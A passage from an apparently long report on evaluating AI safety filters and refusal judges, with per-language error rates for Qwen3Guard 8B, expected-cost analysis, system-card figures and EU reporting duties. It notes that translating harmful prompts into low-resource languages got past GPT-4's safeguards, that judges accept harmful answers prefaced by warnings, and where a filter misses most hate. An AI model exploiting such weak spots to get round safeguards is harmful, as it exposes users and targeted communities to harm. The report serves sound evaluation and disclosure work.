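Solving this for the true rate gives the correction, but the correction needs good estimates of *a* and *b* in every condition. When Ravikumar applied it, the share of invented toys changed moderately, from 49–61% to 44–65%. For films, the sample had only three invented titles to estimate the error rates from, and the corrected share was below zero for three of the four models.

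By the same formula, if *a* and *b* are the same with and without the safety method, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (*a* − *b*). A poor tool that still does better than chance therefore makes the measured effect smaller but keeps its sign. It can hide a reversal, but it cannot create one unless its error rates differ between responses with the method and responses without it.

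Measurement error can produce a false reversal, because the direction of error depends on whether the miss rate or the false-positive rate is higher. A tool that counts too few refusals raises the measured miss rate on harmful requests and lowers the measured false-positive rate on harmless ones, which can make an overcautious model look too permissive.

### Automated refusal judges

Most of the refusal studies use a language model to judge the responses, and the choice of judge can greatly affect the results. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), replacing one judge with another on the same responses raised the measured overall rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%. But the difference between two versions of the prompts, one of the study's main comparisons, only fell from 11.5 points to 9.9. The formula predicts this if each judge makes similar errors on both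 versions.

The direction of the disagreements can also show whether one judge flags responses more readily than the other. On one model's responses, the second judge agreed with 147 of the first judge's 152 findings of unsafe compliance and added 266 more, so the difference was mainly that the second judge had a lower threshold. When the judges decided whether a response was a refusal, they disagreed 25 times in one direction and 24 in the other, so refusal was the more stable outcome to measure.

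Judges also do worse in some languages. Vij and colleagues found that their judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on less than 5% in some others. The most common cause was that the judge accepted responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. Such errors make a model look safer than it is. Most languages had few reviewers, and some of the disagreements may be the reviewers' mistakes.

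This kind of error can create a false reversal. Suppose a safety instruction leaves the true rate of harmful answers at 20%, but makes the model add warnings to them and phrase its refusals more politely. In English, the judge labels half of the harmful answers safe because of the warnings, so measured harm falls to 10%. In another language, the warnings don't affect the judge's labels, but it misclassifies one in ten polite refusals as compliance, so measured harm rises to 28%. The instruction seems to reduce harm in English and increase it in the other language, though it changed only the style of the answers. Vij and colleagues report that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to be indirect, so a tester should check for this problem in those languages.

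Adding a second automated judge is not enough to rule out judge error. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), two automated judges of refusals agreed closely in English and five Indian languages, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.86 in each. Native speakers also agreed closely with the main judge in four of the Indian languages (kappa of 0.85 to 0.91), but much less in Telugu (0.56), so the two judges evidently shared some mistakes. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements between the native speakers and the main judge in Telugu, so the problem may lie more in particular requests than in the language as a whole.

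Other studies also found conditions in which judges were less reliable. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges usually agreed with people on more than 85% of responses, but did worse in Igbo. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a comparison across Indian languages in which judges agreed with people more when choosing between two answers (average kappa 0.49) than when scoring a single answer (0.31).

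A tester can run a matched test on the judge itself. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated the same responses into five languages and had six judges assess every version. On requests about violence and other obvious harms, the judges were consistent about whether a response was a refusal but mostly less consistent about whether it was safe.

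Raw agreement can hide such problems. On requests for financial and similar advice, one judge gave matching refusal labels across languages 99.89% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was zero. Almost none of the responses were refusals, so a judge that always answered "no" would have done just as well.

The most useful check is a sample of human labels from every condition, with and without the safety method. The sample should contain enough refusals and enough compliant answers to estimate both of the judge's error rates. The reviewers should be native speakers who have not seen the judge's verdicts, because seeing a verdict can influence their own.

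## How to report a method whose failure direction changes

The people who choose and run a safety method may work in only one of the tested conditions, and they may weigh the two errors differently from the tester. They therefore need separate figures for each error in each condition, and enough detail to judge whether those figures apply to their own system. Sabadin and colleagues propose several of the entries below for comparing languages. The others come from problems in the remaining cases.

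| Entry | What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model revision, numerical precision, system prompt and active safeguards | Compression alone can bring back facts that unlearning removed |
| Operating point | The threshold, or the labels that lead to a block | The same model can be strict or lax depending on this choice |
| Both error rates | For each condition, the false-positive rate and miss rate, with case counts and intervals | One rate cannot show the direction of error |
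| Separation | The AUC in each condition, beside human accuracy on the same cases | It shows whether a new threshold could help |
| Signed difference | The change in each rate from a named baseline, with a plus or minus | Absolute differences make opposite shifts look alike |
| Worst condition | The condition with the highest rate of each error | An average can hide it |
| Conditions not tested | Languages, lengths, precisions and tools that the test left out | Readers may take silence for a pass |
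| Triggers for a new test | Changes after which the figures may no longer hold | Operators often change a system after its release |

A model's refusal rate means little without the test date and a list of the safeguards that were on, because one model name can cover several configurations. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several configurations of one OpenAI model, all built on the same checkpoint. In a test about evading screening, an early configuration without OpenAI's separate biological classifiers rarely refused requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated configuration that refused every request. The configurations with full production safeguards also refused every request.

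The right baseline depends on the reader's decision. An operator considering a first filter needs a comparison with no filter, and one considering an upgrade needs a comparison with the current version.

The method needs a new test after any repair, when the developer changes the weights, precision, threshold or system prompt, and when new users write in an untested language. Sabadin and colleagues advise builders to treat a fix for false positives in one community as unfinished until they have measured how it affects that community's protection. They also recommend updating the test cases on a schedule, because harmful vocabulary changes faster than harmful behaviour.

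The format also works for methods that do not block anything. For stated confidence, the report lists the overconfident and underconfident parts of the calibration error, as Berta and colleagues define them, instead of the two error rates. For an unlearned model, it lists the rates of under-forgetting and over-forgetting at each numerical precision the developer plans to release.

### The format filled in for Qwen3Guard 8B

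The eleven-language study reports most of what the format requires for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. The next table covers three of the languages. The ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard choice for percentages, calculated from the published rates and case counts. The last two rows use the small Qwen3Guard model as the baseline.

| Measure | English | Arabic | Hindi (Latin script) |
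|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless cases flagged | 26.2% of 973 (23.5–29.1) | 28.7% of 882 (25.8–31.8) | 19.9% of 418 (16.3–23.9) |
| Implicit hate missed | 8.6% of 140 (5.0–14.4) | 63.4% of 145 (55.4–70.8) | 77.1% of 140 (69.5–83.3) |
| Separation (AUC) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers' balanced accuracy | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Change in false-positive rate, in points | −15.1 | −14.7 | −2.8 |
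| Change in miss rate, in points | −6.4 | +13.7 | +5.0 |

The remaining entries are short:

- Version: Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, revision 4505cb1a, at 16-bit precision, with each statement entered as a user's request.
- Operating point: a case counts as flagged only if the model labels it "unsafe".
- Worst condition: romanised Hindi for misses. Polish has the highest false-positive rate, at 31.1%, but the differences between languages in this rate are no larger than chance would produce.
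- Not tested: compressed versions, everyday posts, slurs and threats, Hindi in its own script, text that mixes languages, and more than 100 of the 119 languages that the developers say the model covers.
- Triggers: a new revision, compression, a decision to block "controversial" cases too, or a launch in another language.

Separation is so low in Arabic and romanised Hindi that a new threshold would not help. Native speakers separated the same cases well, so a platform could send uncertain ones to moderators who know the language.

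The intervals for the miss rates are too narrow because many cases share a template. Counting the roughly 140 cases per language as 50 independent ones widens the English interval to about 3–20% and the Arabic one to about 50–75%. The two intervals still do not overlap, so the difference between the languages remains clear.

The changes from the small model are less certain. With so few templates, the rise in misses in Arabic could be due to chance. The researchers released every model's output on every case, so an operator considering the upgrade could compare the two models case by case.

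### From error rates to expected cost

An operator who knows how common harm is, and how much worse one error is than the other, can combine the two rates into an expected cost per case:

cost = (1 − *h*) · *F* + *h* · *k* · *M*.

Here *h* is the share of cases that are harmful, *F* is the false-positive rate, *M* is the miss rate, and *k* is the loss from a miss when the loss from a false positive is 1. If *k* is 5 and 10% of cases are harmful, the loss in romanised Hindi is 0.9 × 0.199 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.771, or 0.565. With no filter, the loss is 5*h*, or 0.5, because every harmful case gets through.

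| Share of cases that are harmful | English | Arabic | Hindi (Latin script) | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.279 | 0.575 | 0.565 | 0.500 |
| 1% | 0.264 | 0.316 | 0.236 | 0.050 |

When 10% of cases are harmful, the filter costs about twice as much per case in romanised Hindi as in English. When 1% are harmful, it costs less in Hindi than in English, so the ranking reverses. The model has the same error rates in both rows, but when harm is rare, false positives make up most of the cost, and the model flags fewer harmless cases in Hindi. The two languages cost the same when

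*h*/(1 − *h*) = (0.262 − 0.199) / (5 × (0.771 − 0.086)),

which gives a harmful share of about 1.8%.

Compared with no filter, the filter also has opposite effects in different languages. At a harmful share of 10%, it lowers the expected cost per case by 0.221 in English but raises it by 0.075 in Arabic and 0.065 in Hindi. It lowers the expected cost only when the harmful share exceeds about 5.4% in English, 13.6% in Arabic and 14.8% in Hindi, so at 1% it raises the expected cost in all three languages.

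These figures illustrate the method but do not predict results on live traffic, because the harmless cases are deliberately hard. Suppose the filter flagged only 1% of everyday harmless messages in every language and its miss rates stayed the same. With 1% of messages harmful, the loss would be 0.050 without the filter. The filter would reduce it to 0.014 in English but only to 0.048 in Hindi, so it would be well worth running in English and almost useless in Hindi.

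The reversed ranking is also weak evidence about the model itself, because it depends on a gap of 6.3 percentage points between the English and Hindi false-positive rates, which could be due to chance. If the true rates were equal, English would rank better whatever the share of harmful inputs.

Platforms differ in how much harmful content they receive and in what happens when a post is flagged. A false positive that sends a post to a moderator for a minute does much less harm than one that deletes it. A developer should therefore publish the error rates and let each operator supply *h* and *k*.

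### What current system cards report

Reporting results by subgroup became an established idea in 2019, when Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a short document, published with a model, that gives the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups and combinations of groups. One of their two example cards, for a smile detector, reported false-positive and false-negative rates by age and gender.

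Developers of large language models now publish much longer system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports both error rates for single requests, with margins of error, in two configurations. One is the model without a system prompt, as developers use it through the API (the interface for other software). The other is Anthropic's chat site, where a system prompt includes safety instructions. The table converts Anthropic's rate of harmless responses into a miss rate.

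| Model | API: harmful requests missed | API: harmless requests refused | Chat site: harmful requests missed | Chat site: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |

The card reports both kinds of error, so readers can see the direction change. Claude Sonnet 5 erred mainly by being too lax on the API and mainly by being too strict on the chat site. Both kinds of error were rare, and the comparison depends partly on how strictly responses are graded. Anthropic grades responses to harmful requests conservatively, and many of the Fable 5.1 responses it marked as failures discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. A more lenient grader would find fewer failures, especially on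 the API.

The tests used seven languages, including Arabic and Hindi, but these overall tables pool them. If each language had the same number of prompts, Fable 5.1's harmless-response rate of 94.67% on the API could come from similar results in every language, or from 98% in six and about 75% in the seventh. The tables also omit the number of test cases, which matters most for the over-refusal rate of 0%. A model that refuses none of *n* harmless requests could still have a true refusal rate as high as about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 requests and 0.01% for 30,000.

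The same tests left out some of the safeguards Anthropic uses in production, such as real-time monitoring, so these figures may understate how strict the deployed system is.

The card also covers longer conversations in which a simulated user tries to steer the model towards harm, and reports the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. Reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. These tests cover several turns, but the card's long-context tests are in its capabilities chapter, not its safety chapters.

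Anthropic also considers both errors in a separate chapter on agents. It reports that the model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as recent Claude models while still helping with harmless security work. It also reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters block less defensive coding work than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card for the models that followed in November. That card also has separate chapters on harmlessness and on agents.

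OpenAI also tests for both errors. It reports in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. The safety chapters of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have headings for agents, multi-turn conversations and users under 18, but none for language or context length. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning to the alignment chapter that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The warning would be easier to act on if OpenAI listed the settings it had not tested.

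### Legal duties to report

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring such a report. Under Article 15, most online platforms that moderate content must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to break these indicators down by official language of the member states.

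All but Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin of the eleven languages in the study are official EU languages. So a very large platform that used Qwen3Guard 8B could meet this duty without publishing a figure for either of the two languages in which the model misses most hate. The Act itself does not require separate false-positive and miss rates, so a single accuracy figure for each language could hide the direction of error.

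Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, taking account of regional and linguistic aspects. Sabadin and colleagues want regulators to also require these assessments to report performance by language for the populations a service serves. That would include Arabic wherever a platform has many Arabic-speaking users. They propose the same for risk assessments under the UK's Online Safety Act.

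The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but it does not require them to break down safety errors by language, context length or precision. For high-risk systems, the instructions for use must state the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, the performance for particular groups of people, but content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

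### Objections to the format

A report that covers every combination of conditions could become too large to produce or read. Eleven languages, four context lengths, three precisions, and use with and without tools make 264 combinations and 528 error rates. If testers start from one reference configuration and change one condition at a time, they need only 17 combinations and 34 rates. This would miss problems that appear only in particular combinations, such as a 4-bit model with Arabic text, so testers should add the combinations that most users will meet. They can also pool rates that do not detectably differ, such as the 8B model's false-positive rates.

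A developer could also choose conditions that make the method look good. Without Arabic and romanised Hindi, Qwen3Guard 8B's worst miss rate would be 24.3%, in Mandarin, instead of 77.1%. Fixing a rule for choosing conditions before testing makes this harder. For example, a developer could commit to testing every language that at least 1% of users write in, and to naming any it leaves out. An outside auditor could choose a few more. The rule should also cover small groups that face serious harm, which a test based only on traffic would tend to leave out.

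Small samples are a weaker objection, because readers can see from the intervals how little a result establishes. When a language has only a handful of cases, reporting "too few cases to tell" is more useful than giving a precise percentage or leaving the cell blank, and developers can see where to collect more.

The most serious objection is that the report could show attackers where protection is weak. Someone who reads that a filter misses 77% of implicit hate in romanised Hindi knows which language to use. But attackers can often find such weaknesses by trial and error. In a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach, cited by Sabadin and colleagues, translating unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages raised how often they got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. For hate speech, withholding this information mostly keeps it from people who could use it well, such as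 buyers, moderators and the communities the filter fails to protect.

The balance is different for biological weapons or cyberattacks, where one successful attempt could do great harm. In these cases, a developer can give detailed figures to regulators and independent testers, and publish a summary without the prompts that worked. It can also repair a weakness before disclosing it. SecureBio gave its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra to OpenAI on October 30, received updated configurations on November 6, and published its account on December 2, about two weeks after the model's release.
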